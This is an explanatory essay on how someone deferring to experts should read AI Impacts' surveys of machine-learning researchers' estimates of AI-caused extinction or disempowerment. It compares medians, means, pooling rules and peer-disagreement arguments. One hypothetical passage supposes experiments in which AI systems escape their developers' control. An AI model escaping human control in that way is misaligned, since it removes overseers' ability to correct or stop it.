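# How a deferential reasoner should use AI researchers' surveyed estimates of extinction risk

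## What the three surveys found and what it means to defer to them

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, a research organisation called AI Impacts and its collaborators surveyed people who publish at the leading machine-learning conferences about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the questions were about when machines would be able to fold laundry, write a bestseller or do every human job. A few were about how advanced AI would turn out for humanity. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, and this is the figure people usually quote.

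Few readers can check such a figure for themselves, so someone who has never trained a neural network might reasonably decide to believe whatever AI researchers believe. This policy rarely causes difficulty with bridges or vaccines, but it does here because the surveys don't yield a single figure. In 2023 the median answer was 5 percent, but the average was 9. When the same pool of researchers answered questions that explicitly mentioned extinction, the averages ran from 14 to 19 percent, though the medians were still 5 or 10. A year earlier, a quarter of respondents had answered 0, while about one in eleven had answered 50 or more. So even a reader who trusts the researchers and defers to them has to choose among medians and averages that range from 5 to 19 percent.

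### Credence, odds, median and mean

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone with a credence of 5 percent thinks the claim is about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of twenty balls. A credence can also be expressed as odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, or p/(1 − p). Five percent is odds of 1 to 19, 10 percent is 1 to 9, and 50 percent is even odds. Odds are useful because new evidence multiplies them. If someone starts at 1 to 19 and then learns something that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, their odds become 4 to 19, or about 17 percent.

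Evidence multiplies a person's odds, and odds of 0 stay at 0 whatever they are multiplied by, so someone with a credence of exactly 0 could never change their mind. It seems unlikely that a quarter of machine-learning researchers are that certain about the future of their own field, so many of those who typed 0 presumably meant "too small to bother with". But they did type 0, and some ways of combining answers give very different results for 0 and 0.1%.

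An imaginary panel of five researchers can illustrate the remaining terms. They put the chance of catastrophe at 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55 percent. The median is the middle answer in the ranking, here 5 percent. The mean is the ordinary average, here 16.2 percent. The interquartile range is the distance between the answers a quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking, here 1 and 20 percent, so 19 percentage points. All three figures match the real ones for the extinction question that most people answered in 2023.

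If the most worried member of the panel moves from 55 to 95 percent, the mean rises to 24.2 percent and the median doesn't change. The median depends only on how many answers lie on each side of it, while the mean also depends on how far away they are. A minority with high answers can therefore pull the mean up a long way, but low answers can't pull it down as far because nobody can answer below 0. This is why the surveys' means are higher than their medians.

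The headline median of 5 percent means that the researcher in the middle of the ranking gives disaster a 1-in-20 chance, and half of the others give it at least that much. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against reading it to mean that 5 percent of researchers expect disaster and the other 95 percent expect none.

### Who received the surveys and who replied

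The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018), targeted everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. The researchers contacted 1,634 authors in May and June 2016, and 352 of them, or 21 percent, responded. The questionnaire took about twelve minutes, and respondents were paid. The invitation did not describe the questions, so that people with strong views on AI risk would have no special reason to respond.

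The second survey drew on the same two conferences and asked almost the same questions. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team randomly divided the people who had published at those conferences in 2021 between its own survey and another group's. It wrote to everyone in its share whose address it could find, about 4,271 people. Between June and August 2022 it received 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17 percent.

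The third survey was far larger. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, added four more venues (the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR) and gathered the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. In a pilot, a small group offered $50 replied at a substantially higher rate than another offered nothing, so the researchers offered everybody the money. They had 2,778 replies, or 15 percent, when the survey closed on 24 October 2023. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that a reply means answering at least one question, though 95 percent of those who replied seem to have reached the end.

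With response rates of 15 to 21 percent, the researchers who replied could differ considerably from those who did not. Such rates are not unusual for surveys of specialists, however. Grace and colleagues cite a survey of life scientists that had a response rate of 15.7 percent.

To keep the questionnaire short, the team gave each person a random selection of the questions. In 2023 almost everyone, 2,704 people, answered the question about good and bad outcomes. Each participant also received one of three differently worded questions about extinction, with roughly half getting the first version and a quarter getting each of the others. In 2022 only 311 people answered any extinction question. Nobody saw two versions, so comparing answers between versions means comparing different, randomly assigned groups of people.

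### What the questions asked

All three surveys defined "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the later two, the team also told respondents to ignore tasks that require being human, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anybody adopted it. This is a demanding standard. Grace and colleagues adapted it from an earlier survey's definition, which required only a machine that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person.

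The *outcome question* uses this definition and begins, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." Respondents then say how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run" by splitting 100 percent among five outcomes. The best of these is "extremely good", illustrated by human flourishing that grows rapidly, and the worst is "extremely bad", illustrated by human extinction. The three in between are on balance good, more or less neutral, and on balance bad.

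That last box gives extinction only as an example, so a respondent could also have had in mind a permanent dictatorship, or a collapse from which humanity slowly recovers. To find out what respondents meant, the team began asking the *extinction questions* in 2022. Each begins "What probability do you put on", names a cause, and continues "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause is "future AI advances" in one version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in another. A third version, new in 2023, repeats the "future AI advances" wording and adds "within the next 100 years" at the end.

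Researchers have to answer the outcome question as though HLMI will someday exist, even if they doubt it, but the extinction questions don't require that assumption. Someone who gives HLMI an 80 percent chance of ever existing, and extinction a 10 percent chance if it does, should answer 8 percent to an extinction question, plus a little for the risk from lesser AI systems. Only the third extinction question has a time limit. The outcome question covers "the long run", and the other two extinction questions cover the whole future.

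The extinction questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The team left that phrase undefined, but it plainly includes futures in which people survive and never regain control of their own affairs. A person's credence in extinction alone cannot be higher than their answer to the combined question, and it could be much lower. Reporting these results as researchers' estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone therefore overstates the severity of the outcome they were asked about.

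### The results

The table gives the figures for the "extremely bad" box of the outcome question and for the three extinction questions. A dash means the published write-ups give no figure.

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question: "extremely bad" | 2016 | – | 5% | – | – |
| | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | – |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | – |
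| Extinction: future AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 19 points |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Extinction: inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 29 points |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Extinction: future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The answers barely changed from 2022 to 2023, even though ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and AI risk became a topic for newspapers and governments. On both extinction questions that the team repeated, the medians and interquartile ranges are identical and the means moved by about a point or less. The exception is the mean on the outcome question, which fell from 14 to 9 percent. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but that probably does not explain the drop, because where Grace and colleagues checked, the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample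 held very similar opinions to the rest. AI Impacts notes that a separate team, Zhang and colleagues, asked researchers a similar but not identical question in 2019 and got a median of 2 percent rather than 5.

Two results in the table are odd. The second extinction question is about human failure to control AI, which is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it should have drawn lower answers than the first, but it drew higher ones. The outcome question assumes HLMI and has a vaguer worst case, so it should, if anything, have drawn higher answers than the extinction questions, but its 2023 mean is the lowest in the table. Both results look like framing effects, in which the way a question is put changes the answers.

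The spread of the answers matters more to someone who wants to defer than any single row does. Answers to the first extinction question in 2023 were very lopsided, with a median of 5 percent and an interquartile range of 19 points. The first quartile must lie between 0 and 5 percent, so the third must lie between 19 and 24. At least a quarter of respondents therefore gave a chance of roughly one in five or more. The mean of 16.2 percent also reflects these high answers. The lower half of respondents, with nobody above 5 percent, can contribute at most 2.5 points to it, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27 percent.

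The published shares let us roughly reconstruct the full distribution of answers to the outcome question in 2023. About 42 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability below 5 percent, 20 percent gave it from 5 to just under 10, 28 percent gave it from 10 to just under 25, and 10 percent gave it 25 or more. The share at 10 percent or above was therefore 38 percent, down from 48 percent in 2022. On the extinction questions, that share was higher, between 41 and 51 percent depending on the version. The 51 percent must come from the question about losing control, since its median answer was 10 percent. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues combine the two kinds of question in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of the 2023 paper, and give the range as 38 to 51 percent.

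In 2022, 25 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome, "extremely bad," a probability of exactly 0. For 2023, we can only calculate an upper limit. Grace and colleagues report that 64 percent gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcomes, so at most 36 percent gave the worst one a probability of 0. AI Impacts found that the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome a probability of 50 percent or more tripled, from 3 percent in 2016 to 9 percent in 2022.

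Most individual researchers are unsure whether outcomes will be good or bad, rather than divided into confident optimists and confident pessimists. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to the worst category of outcome. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to the best category.

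### The modest position

Gregory Lewis defends a strong form of deference in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017). Lewis argues that, on nearly every question, people should base their credence on the balance of opinion among those at least as well placed to judge as they are, and count their own impression as just one opinion among equals. We can call someone who does this a *modest reasoner*. When others are better placed, a modest reasoner gives their own impression almost no weight. Lewis compares this to reading the time off a sundial with an atomic clock in view, since the sundial gives you no further information once you have looked at the clock.

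The argument for giving equally reliable people's opinions equal weight uses the example of Adam and Beatrice, who are trying to decide whether a tree is an oak. They are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's reasons, but Adam puts the probability at 80 percent and Beatrice at 40. An outsider who knew nothing about trees, and knew only that the two were equally reliable, would have no reason to favour either estimate and would settle on 60 percent. Adam and Beatrice also know they are equally reliable. Adam should therefore move to 60 percent too, because the fact that an opinion is his own is no evidence that it is better.

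Philosophers had worked through this kind of case a decade earlier. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, observes that people have limited evidence and do not always respond well to it, so part of being rational is allowing for both failings. Disagreeing with someone equally capable is an opportunity to do that. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives probably the sharpest argument against favouring your own judgment in such disagreements. Suppose you and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge of horse races, watch many races and often disagree about which horse won. Suppose also that in each disagreement you are 70 percent confident that you are the one who saw correctly. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about seventy, and you would conclude that you are the better judge. That conclusion would be absurd, because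 nobody has checked a single result and you would be relying only on the fact that the two of you disagree.

Elga argues that giving a peer's opinion equal weight doesn't always require you to treat your two answers as equally likely. In an example he takes from Christensen, you work out that each person owes $28 of a restaurant bill, and your friend, who is normally as good at arithmetic as you are, says $280. Before doing the sum, you would have said that if one of you came up with a figure the other found insane, the person who came up with it was probably wrong. Elga thinks this earlier estimate of who would be right in such circumstances should guide you. For the same reason, he denies that giving equal weight always means averaging two people's probabilities.

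A more worrying objection is that modesty leaves people with no convictions, because clever and well-informed people disagree about nearly everything interesting. Elga replies that people seldom regard their opponents as equals on tangled subjects. If Ann thinks that Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, then Ann has reason to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Two AI researchers who disagree about extinction could discount each other's views for the same reason, since they very likely also disagree about how fast AI will advance and how hard it is to make it safe. The reader of a survey mostly cannot do this, because someone with no settled views on those related questions has no basis for judging which respondents are reliable, and so has to treat them alike.

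Lewis concedes that most epistemologists reject so strong a version of modesty, in which case a modest reasoner should apparently defer to them and stop being modest. Lewis exempts modesty from its own rule and admits that this is inelegant. In practice, the harder problem may be choosing whom to defer to. In the early 1940s, someone asking whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming would have got one answer from experts on explosives and the opposite answer from the physicists of the Manhattan Project. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, but as Grace and colleagues themselves point out, they may lack practice in forecasting and expertise in the non-technical factors that will shape how AI develops. Still, it is hard to name a group that is clearly better qualified, and the modest reasoner is usually less qualified than the researchers.

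### From one expert to thousands

For a single expert, Elga has an exact rule. If H is a claim about tomorrow's weather and you completely trust the forecaster, then

P(H | the forecaster's probability for H is x) = x.

In words, if you learn that the forecaster's credence is 60 percent, yours should become 60 percent. If you trust the forecaster's judgment but know something the forecaster does not, for instance that you have been secretly seeding the clouds, you should adopt the credence the forecaster would have after learning it. In symbols, P(H | the forecaster has P′) = P′(H | X), where P′ stands for the forecaster's probabilities and X for your extra information. Anyone who reads the 2023 answers today is in this second position, because the respondents answered in October 2023 and did not know what AI systems would do afterward.

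Neither version settles what to believe after hearing from two forecasters, let alone 2,704. Suppose a reader trusts researchers A and B completely. The rule fixes the reader's credence on hearing only that A's estimate is 5 percent, or only that B's is 20 percent, but not on hearing both. Lewis passes on an example from the programmer Hal Finney. Someone tosses two coins out of sight. One friend sees only the first coin, another sees only the second, and each reports a 50 percent credence that both landed heads. A listener who hears only one report should also be at 50 percent, but a listener who hears both should be certain that both coins landed heads, because a friend who had seen tails would have reported 0. Taking the mean or median of the two reports would wrongly give 50 percent.

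Unlike people looking at separate coins, AI researchers mostly read the same papers and hear the same arguments, so a hundred similar answers may carry little more information than ten would. Elga says in a footnote that extending his view to many peers would require taking into account how independently they reached their conclusions, but he sets this complication aside for simplicity. His own example of a large group is 99 people who do a sum and all get the same result, which differs from yours. In that case you should obviously give in, and you don't need a theory of how to combine their answers because the answers are identical.

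A reader cannot completely trust every respondent, as the zeros show. If your credence in H is 0 on hearing A say 0, it remains 0 on also hearing B's answer, whatever that answer is. A reader who treated every 2022 respondent as an expert in Elga's sense would therefore have to adopt the answer of the quarter who said 0, and would have no consistent credence if even one other respondent said 100 percent. Deferring to a group therefore has to mean something looser than deferring completely to each of its members.

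Equal weighting works well enough for Adam and Beatrice, but the median and the mean of two numbers are always the same. Both give 60 for answers of 80 and 40, so we cannot tell which to use from the standard two-person cases in the literature on disagreement. With three or more people, the median and the mean can differ. For the panel of five, with answers of 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55, the median is 5 and the mean is 16.2. One can argue that the median gives everyone equal weight, since each person counts once in the ranking, but one can equally argue that the mean does, since each person contributes a fifth of the total. The modest reasoner therefore needs a *pooling rule*, a formula that turns many people's probabilities into one, and cannot derive it from modesty alone. Lewis acknowledges this in a note, conceding that straight averaging does not quite work, for technical reasons, and leaving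 a more exact account for later.

Each respondent's five answers to the outcome question add up to 100 percent, and so do the five means, apart from rounding. But the five medians added up to only 75 percent in 2023 (10, 25, 20, 15 and 5) and 60 percent in 2022. Credences in the five outcomes have to total 100 percent, so someone who wants to adopt the median for every outcome has to scale the medians up. This raises the 5 percent median to nearly 7 percent for 2023 and a little over 8 percent for 2022.

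It is also unclear which kind of credence the respondents were reporting. Lewis distinguishes a person's own impression of how likely something is from their estimate after taking everyone else's views into account, and recommends publishing the first. If Beatrice moves halfway towards Adam's estimate, to 60 percent, and reports 60, a third person who averages the two reports counts Adam's view one and a half times. The survey questions ask only what probability people put on an event. A researcher who privately leans towards 30 percent but knows that most colleagues think this alarmist might answer 30 or 10, and the data would not show which kind of credence the answer was.

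Lewis offers a rough working rule: find the relevant experts, believe what they converge on, and if they do not converge, have little confidence in any answer. Within each of the three surveys, AI researchers' probabilities for the "extremely bad" outcome ranged from 0 to more than 50%. The median was the same in all three surveys over seven years, but this is agreement between samples, which can easily be mistaken for consensus among researchers.

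## The case for adopting the median answer

One good reason for a modest reasoner who wants a single number from the surveys to pick the median, 5 percent, is that careless answers have little effect on it. When Grace and colleagues cleaned the 2023 data, they found 196 participants who had said an event was less likely to have happened by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Others typed a calendar year where the form wanted a number of years. These mistakes were in answers about timing, and nobody could spot a careless answer about extinction, because any number from 0 to 100 could be someone's opinion. But if someone typed 60 and meant 6, the mistake wouldn't change a median of 5, since both numbers are above it.

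The 2023 outcome question shows roughly how much interference the median can withstand. About 38 percent of its 2,704 respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of 10 percent or more. Campaigners would have had to add about 660 replies of 100 percent to raise the median to 10 percent. Those replies would have raised the mean from 9 percent to about 27 percent.

People also have little reason to exaggerate if they know that readers will look at the median. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 20 percent and wants to raise the figure AI Impacts publishes toward that. Answering 90 would raise the mean more than answering 20 would, but both answers would have the same effect on the median because both are above it.

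The median also doesn't depend on how small a chance the people who typed 0 or 1 really had in mind, as AI Impacts points out in its 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods. AI Impacts also works through a worst case for dropout, in which the least worried 5 percent of participants quit before the end and the least worried 5 percent of the remainder skipped the extinction question. If they had all answered, the median would still have been 5 percent.

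### How stable the 5 percent is

Besides staying the same across the three surveys, the outcome question's median was 5 percent in 2023 in every group for which Grace and colleagues published medians on that question: academia and industry, people who took their first degree in Asia, in North America or elsewhere, and people who had thought more or less about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. (Another table in the same preprint has 71 percent of those who had thought a lot giving the worst outcome more than 10 percent. That is incompatible with a median of 5 for the group, and hard to square with 38 percent for the whole sample, so it is probably a mistake.)

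The agreement is not quite universal. On the extinction questions, people who had studied in Asia had a median of 10 percent. On the outcome question, AI Impacts reports that 57.8 percent of all respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance, but only 48 percent of those with twenty or more years in their field did, so the median for that group was below 5 percent.

Some of the median's stability over time looks like luck. In 2022, 48 percent of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10 percent chance. Because answers cluster on round numbers, with few between 5 and 10, the median would have jumped from 5 to 10 if about a dozen of the 559 respondents had typed 10 instead of 5. Making extreme answers more extreme is therefore very unlikely to move the median, but a small shift of opinion near the middle can double it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, makes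 a similar complaint about the extinction questions, where the median is 5 when 47 percent of answers are 10 or above, and 10 when 51 percent are. Thezvi considers both figures misleading and thinks the "real" median is more like 8.

The wording may matter too. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues in which the median was 2 percent and the mean was 7 percent, and 11 percent of respondents put all their probability on the two good outcomes. AI Impacts points out that the team had reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so the lower median may not reflect a real difference of opinion. Even so, the consistent median of 5 percent comes from only one questionnaire.

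### An expert in the middle of the field

The median is also close to what many researchers think. In 2023, about a fifth of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability from 5 to just under 10 percent, so a reader who adopts 5 percent roughly shares the opinion of several hundred experts. Presumably no respondent answered 16.2 percent. A reader whose policy is to believe what experts believe can be reassured that some experts hold roughly the view the median expresses.

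But the ranking is by answer, and the person in the middle may not be well informed about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), another survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. A modest reasoner might prefer to defer to those who have thought about the question. In the 2023 survey, people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9 percent on the extinction questions, while those who had thought little gave a median of 5 percent. Grace and colleagues note that such differences are hard to interpret. Thinking about a topic presumably improves people's predictions, but people may also think about it because it already worries them.

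### The figure closest to all the answers

Another argument for the median is that it has the smallest average distance to the answers. The panel of five gave answers of 0, 1, 5, 20 and 55, so the median is 5. The distances from 5 are 5, 4, 0, 15 and 50 points, or 14.8 on average. Moving up to 6 adds a point to three of the distances and takes a point off the other two, so the average rises. Moving down to 4 has the same effect. At the mean, 16.2, the average distance is about 17 points.

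*Aggregating Probabilistic Judgments* (2019) describes a family of methods for finding the collective verdict closest to the individual ones. They can measure closeness by the sum of the distances or by the largest distance alone. Minimizing the largest distance would put the panel at 27.5, halfway between its two most extreme members, which is hard to recommend. Minimizing the sum gives the median, which seems much more sensible.

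It is less clear that someone forming a belief should want to be close to the panel's answers. Someone who has to announce a figure on the panel's behalf and wants to upset its members as little as possible should announce 5, but someone forming a belief wants to be right. The median can help with that when the outlying answers are mistakes. If five people measure a table and one misreads the tape, the median of the five lengths is a good guess. The same is true of the AI survey if the high answers are mistakes, but if they come from researchers who have noticed something the others missed, taking the median discards most of what those researchers know. The reader of a survey usually can't tell which explanation is closer to the truth.

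*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) objects more generally that medians, means and similar measures use forecasters' information inefficiently. These measures always fall between the lowest and highest forecasts, even when, as in Finney's two-coin case, the forecasters jointly know enough to justify a figure outside that range. This objection applies equally to the mean and the median, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

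There is a further problem with absolute distance, which shows up when a believer uses it to measure distance from the truth. In the end the catastrophe either happens, so that the right answer was 100, or it doesn't, and the right answer was 0. Suppose the evidence really supports 20 percent. Someone who says 20 will be 80 points out with a probability of 0.2 and 20 points out with a probability of 0.8:

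0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32 points on average.

If the probability of extinction is 20 percent, someone who says 0 will be 100 points out with a probability of 0.2 and exactly right otherwise, for an average error of 20 points. Saying 0 gives the smallest expected distance from the truth for any probability below 50 percent, so nobody who takes a 20 percent risk seriously should want to be scored this way. Squaring the distances removes the problem, but the figure with the smallest average squared distance to the answers is the mean, not the median. This doesn't prove that the median, 5 percent, is the wrong credence, but it does suggest that having the smallest average distance to the answers isn't much of a reason to adopt it.

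### Five percent of researchers, or a 5 percent chance

AI Impacts warns against misreading the 5 percent as a share of researchers. This mistake would change the credence a deferential reader should adopt. If, for example, 5 percent of researchers were certain of disaster and 95 percent were certain of safety, the median answer would be 0, and a reader who followed the median should conclude that there is no risk.

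More than half of the 2023 respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance. AI Impacts remarks that the misreading would be much less alarming than this result.

### Five medians that cannot be one person's credences

If the median is a good guide to the worst outcome, it should also be a good guide to the other four. But the 2022 medians, from best outcome to worst, were 10, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent. They add up to only 60 percent, so a reader can't adopt all five as they stand.

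The shortfall comes from taking the medians separately. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cara each spread 100 percent over three outcomes. Ann gives 90 to the first, Bob gives 90 to the second and Cara gives 90 to the third, and each gives 5 to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is 5, so the three medians add up to 15. Each outcome has only one supporter, and the median stays at 5 however high that supporter's answer is.

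In the 2022 survey, the median was 14 points lower than the mean for the best outcome and 9 points lower for the worst, but only 3 points lower for the neutral one. The gaps are largest for the two extreme outcomes because a minority of researchers think them quite likely, while most give them little probability. One would expect the same pattern for human extinction, which makes the median awkward to rely on there.

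The obvious repair is to scale the medians up so that they total 100, which turns the 5 percent for 2022 into 8.3. A reader could instead divide the missing points equally among the five outcomes, which changes the medians as little as possible if one measures the change by the sum of squared differences.

| Year | The five medians, best outcome to worst | Sum | Worst outcome after scaling up | Worst outcome after equal sharing |
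|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 20, 25, 20, 10, 5 | 80 | 6.3% | 9% |
| 2022 | 10, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 60 | 8.3% | 13% |
| 2023 | 10, 25, 20, 15, 5 | 75 | 6.7% | 10% |

The repaired median is no longer constant. Under either method, it rises from 2016 to 2022 and falls again in 2023. Only one of the five medians had stayed the same for all seven years, or two if we ignore the slight change in the neutral category in 2022.

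Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, considers repairs of this kind using two imaginary influenza experts whose credences are incoherent. Amira gives a pandemic in a certain year 50 percent and no pandemic 10 percent, while Benito gives them 20 and 60. One could fix each expert's credences and then combine them, or combine them first and fix the result, and the two procedures may give different results. This choice doesn't arise for the survey, because each respondent's answers were already coherent and became incoherent only when combined. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, suggest finding the coherent set of probabilities that differs least from the given ones. One measure of difference they use, binary KL-divergence, compares both the chance that each event happens and the chance that it doesn't. Repairing the 2022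 medians with this measure gives the worst outcome about 9 percent. The same five medians therefore lead to 8, 9 or 13 percent depending on the repair, and deferring to the middle researcher gives the reader no basis for choosing one.

### What happens if the worried half doubles its estimates

The median's insensitivity to extreme answers protects it from pranksters, but it can also hide large differences in opinion. Suppose every answer above 5 percent to the 2023 outcome question were doubled, up to a maximum of 100. The 28 percent of researchers who said between 10 and 25 would then say between 20 and 50, and the 10 percent who said 25 or more would think catastrophe at least as likely as not. Most people would call this a much more frightened field, but the median would still be 5 percent. It would also still be 5 percent if the 42 percent of researchers below the median had all answered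 0.

A defender of the median can happily accept this if a scary film caused the doubling. But if the worried researchers doubled their estimates after a series of experiments in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, and the others hadn't read the results, a reader who kept to the median would learn nothing from the experiments. A real change of this type occurred between 2016 and 2022, when the share of researchers who gave the worst outcome at least a 50 percent chance tripled. The median doesn't show that this happened, or whether it was due to evidence or to mood.

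### Two ways to defend it

One way to avoid the incoherence is to treat the question as yes or no. Either HLMI turns out extremely badly or it doesn't, and someone who gives the first a 5 percent chance gives the second 95 percent. The medians of these two answers always add up to 100, because ranking people by one answer reverses their ranking by the other, so the same person is in the middle of both rankings. The extinction questions are already yes or no, so the objection about the five medians doesn't apply to their medians of 5 and 10 percent.

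This reply works only for a reader who wants the probability of one outcome. A reader who asks the same yes-or-no question about each of the other four outcomes gets the other four medians back, and the five still don't add up to 100%. That is a nuisance for someone weighing the danger of advanced AI against its benefits, who also needs a credence in the extremely good outcome. The reader also can't get the chance of a bad future of either kind by adding the 2023 medians for "on balance bad" (15%) and "extremely bad" (5%). They would have to add each respondent's two figures and take the median of the totals. A defender who gives this reply concedes that the median is a way of answering one question at a time, and that the answers together may not form a coherent set of beliefs.

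The other defence treats the median as a summary of opinion rather than a credence. The medians for different questions then need not match any one respondent's answers, just as the median height and median weight in a town may not belong to the same resident. AI Impacts mostly uses the figure this way. It argues that the survey disproves the claim that nobody working in AI is worried, and recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates that call for more analysis rather than acting on the exact numbers.

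Medians are also useful for comparing groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard University a version of the extinction question. The median answer beforehand was in the 40 to 60 percent band, against 5 percent for the researchers, and the paper attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend. But even as a summary, a median should be reported with other statistics. When *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the question, the median was 10 percent and the middle 90 percent of estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. That median is only 5 points above the researchers', yet at least a quarter of the researchers gave answers above 15.8 percent. Thezvi recommends reporting a median of 5 to 10 percent, depending on the framing, together with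 a mean of 9 to 19 percent.

Using the median only as a summary avoids nearly every objection to it, including the sum of 60. But a modest reasoner who wants to know what to believe then learns only what the researcher in the middle believes. To adopt that belief, they would need a reason beyond the median itself to think that the high answers are mostly errors, like the misread tape.

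## The case for averaging the answers

If the high answers in the survey are mostly errors, the median is a good way to ignore them. A reader who can't tell whether they are errors needs a rule that allows for the possibility that the worried researchers are right, as the mean does. On the main extinction question of 2023, which asked about "future AI advances", the 1,321 answers had a mean of 16.2 percent, about three times the median.

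### Not knowing whom to trust

Suppose that one respondent has judged the evidence well, that the other answers add nothing to that person's, and that the reader has no idea who the good judge is. With n respondents there are n possibilities, each with a probability of 1/n. If respondent i is the good judge, the right credence is that respondent's answer, pᵢ. By the law of total probability, the reader should multiply the probability of each possibility by the credence that would be right in that case, and add up the results:

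P(catastrophe) = (1/n) × p₁ + (1/n) × p₂ + … + (1/n) × pₙ

Statisticians call taking the mean of the answers *linear pooling*. They use the same name when the answers are weighted unequally, as long as the weights add up to 1. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, trace the method to a 1961 paper by Stone, or even to Laplace.

The argument comes from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, and it holds only if the reader has no idea who the good judge is, even after seeing the answers. A reader who thinks someone answering 75 percent is half as likely to be the good judge as someone answering 5 percent should give the 75 percent answer half as much weight.

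It is more realistic to suppose that machine-learning researchers fall into a few schools of thought about extinction, one of which is roughly right, than that one researcher is right and the other 1,320 have nothing to contribute. The mean is then the correct credence if each school's chance of being right is proportional to its share of the respondents. Proportionality is a substantial assumption, because a school can be large for reasons that have little to do with truth. But a modest reasoner, who has agreed to count equally well-placed people equally, has already accepted something like it.

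Sampling error is a minor worry. Grace and colleagues report a standard deviation of 23 points for this question, so with 1,321 answers the standard error of the mean is about 0.6 points. Another random sample of the same size from people equally willing to reply would very likely have a mean between 15 and 17.5 percent.

### Why the mean suits decisions

The individual answers are awkward to work with, so we can use a small hypothetical panel instead. Its ten researchers answer 0.1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 75 percent. Their median is 5 percent and their interquartile range is 19 points, as in the real data, and their mean is 15.9 percent.

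Suppose that a safety measure costs 10 units of money and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that costs 100. The measure is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent. Six of the ten researchers would refuse, one would be indifferent and three would buy, so someone who used the median estimate would refuse. But the six each expect the purchase to lose between 5 and 9.9 units, while the three buyers expect it to gain 10, 30 and 65. The average expected gain across all ten is 5.9 units.

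The mean gives the same result, since 0.159 × 100 − 10 = 5.9. Expected value rises in a straight line with probability, so averaging the researchers' probabilities always leads to the same decision as averaging their expected gains. A reader who thinks any of the ten might be the good judge should therefore buy, even though most of the panel advises against it. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes a similar point about two experts, one of whom says 1 or 3 percent while the other says 0.01 percent or far less. If the event is important enough for such differences to matter, the reader should care much more about the possibility that the first expert has good reasons than about the possibility that the second does.

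The argument fails when the quantity that matters isn't a linear function of the probability. If one engineer puts a dam's yearly chance of failure at 5 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent, the first expects the dam to last 20 years and the second expects 1,000. Someone who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should expect 510 years, the average of their estimates. Averaging the yearly chances first gives 2.55 percent, which implies only about 39 years. A commenter on the LessWrong post suggests the sensible rule of thumb of averaging the quantity you care about. The answers to the extinction questions are total probabilities of a catastrophe, so the problem arises only for a reader who converts them into yearly risks.

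### A few answers supply most of the average

In the panel of ten, the answers of 20, 40 and 75 percent contribute 13.5 of the mean's 15.9 percentage points, while the five lowest answers together contribute less than one. Giving the 75 percent answer half weight lowers the mean to 12.8 percent, and excluding it lowers the mean to 9.3 percent. Dropping both the highest and the lowest answer gives 10.5 percent.

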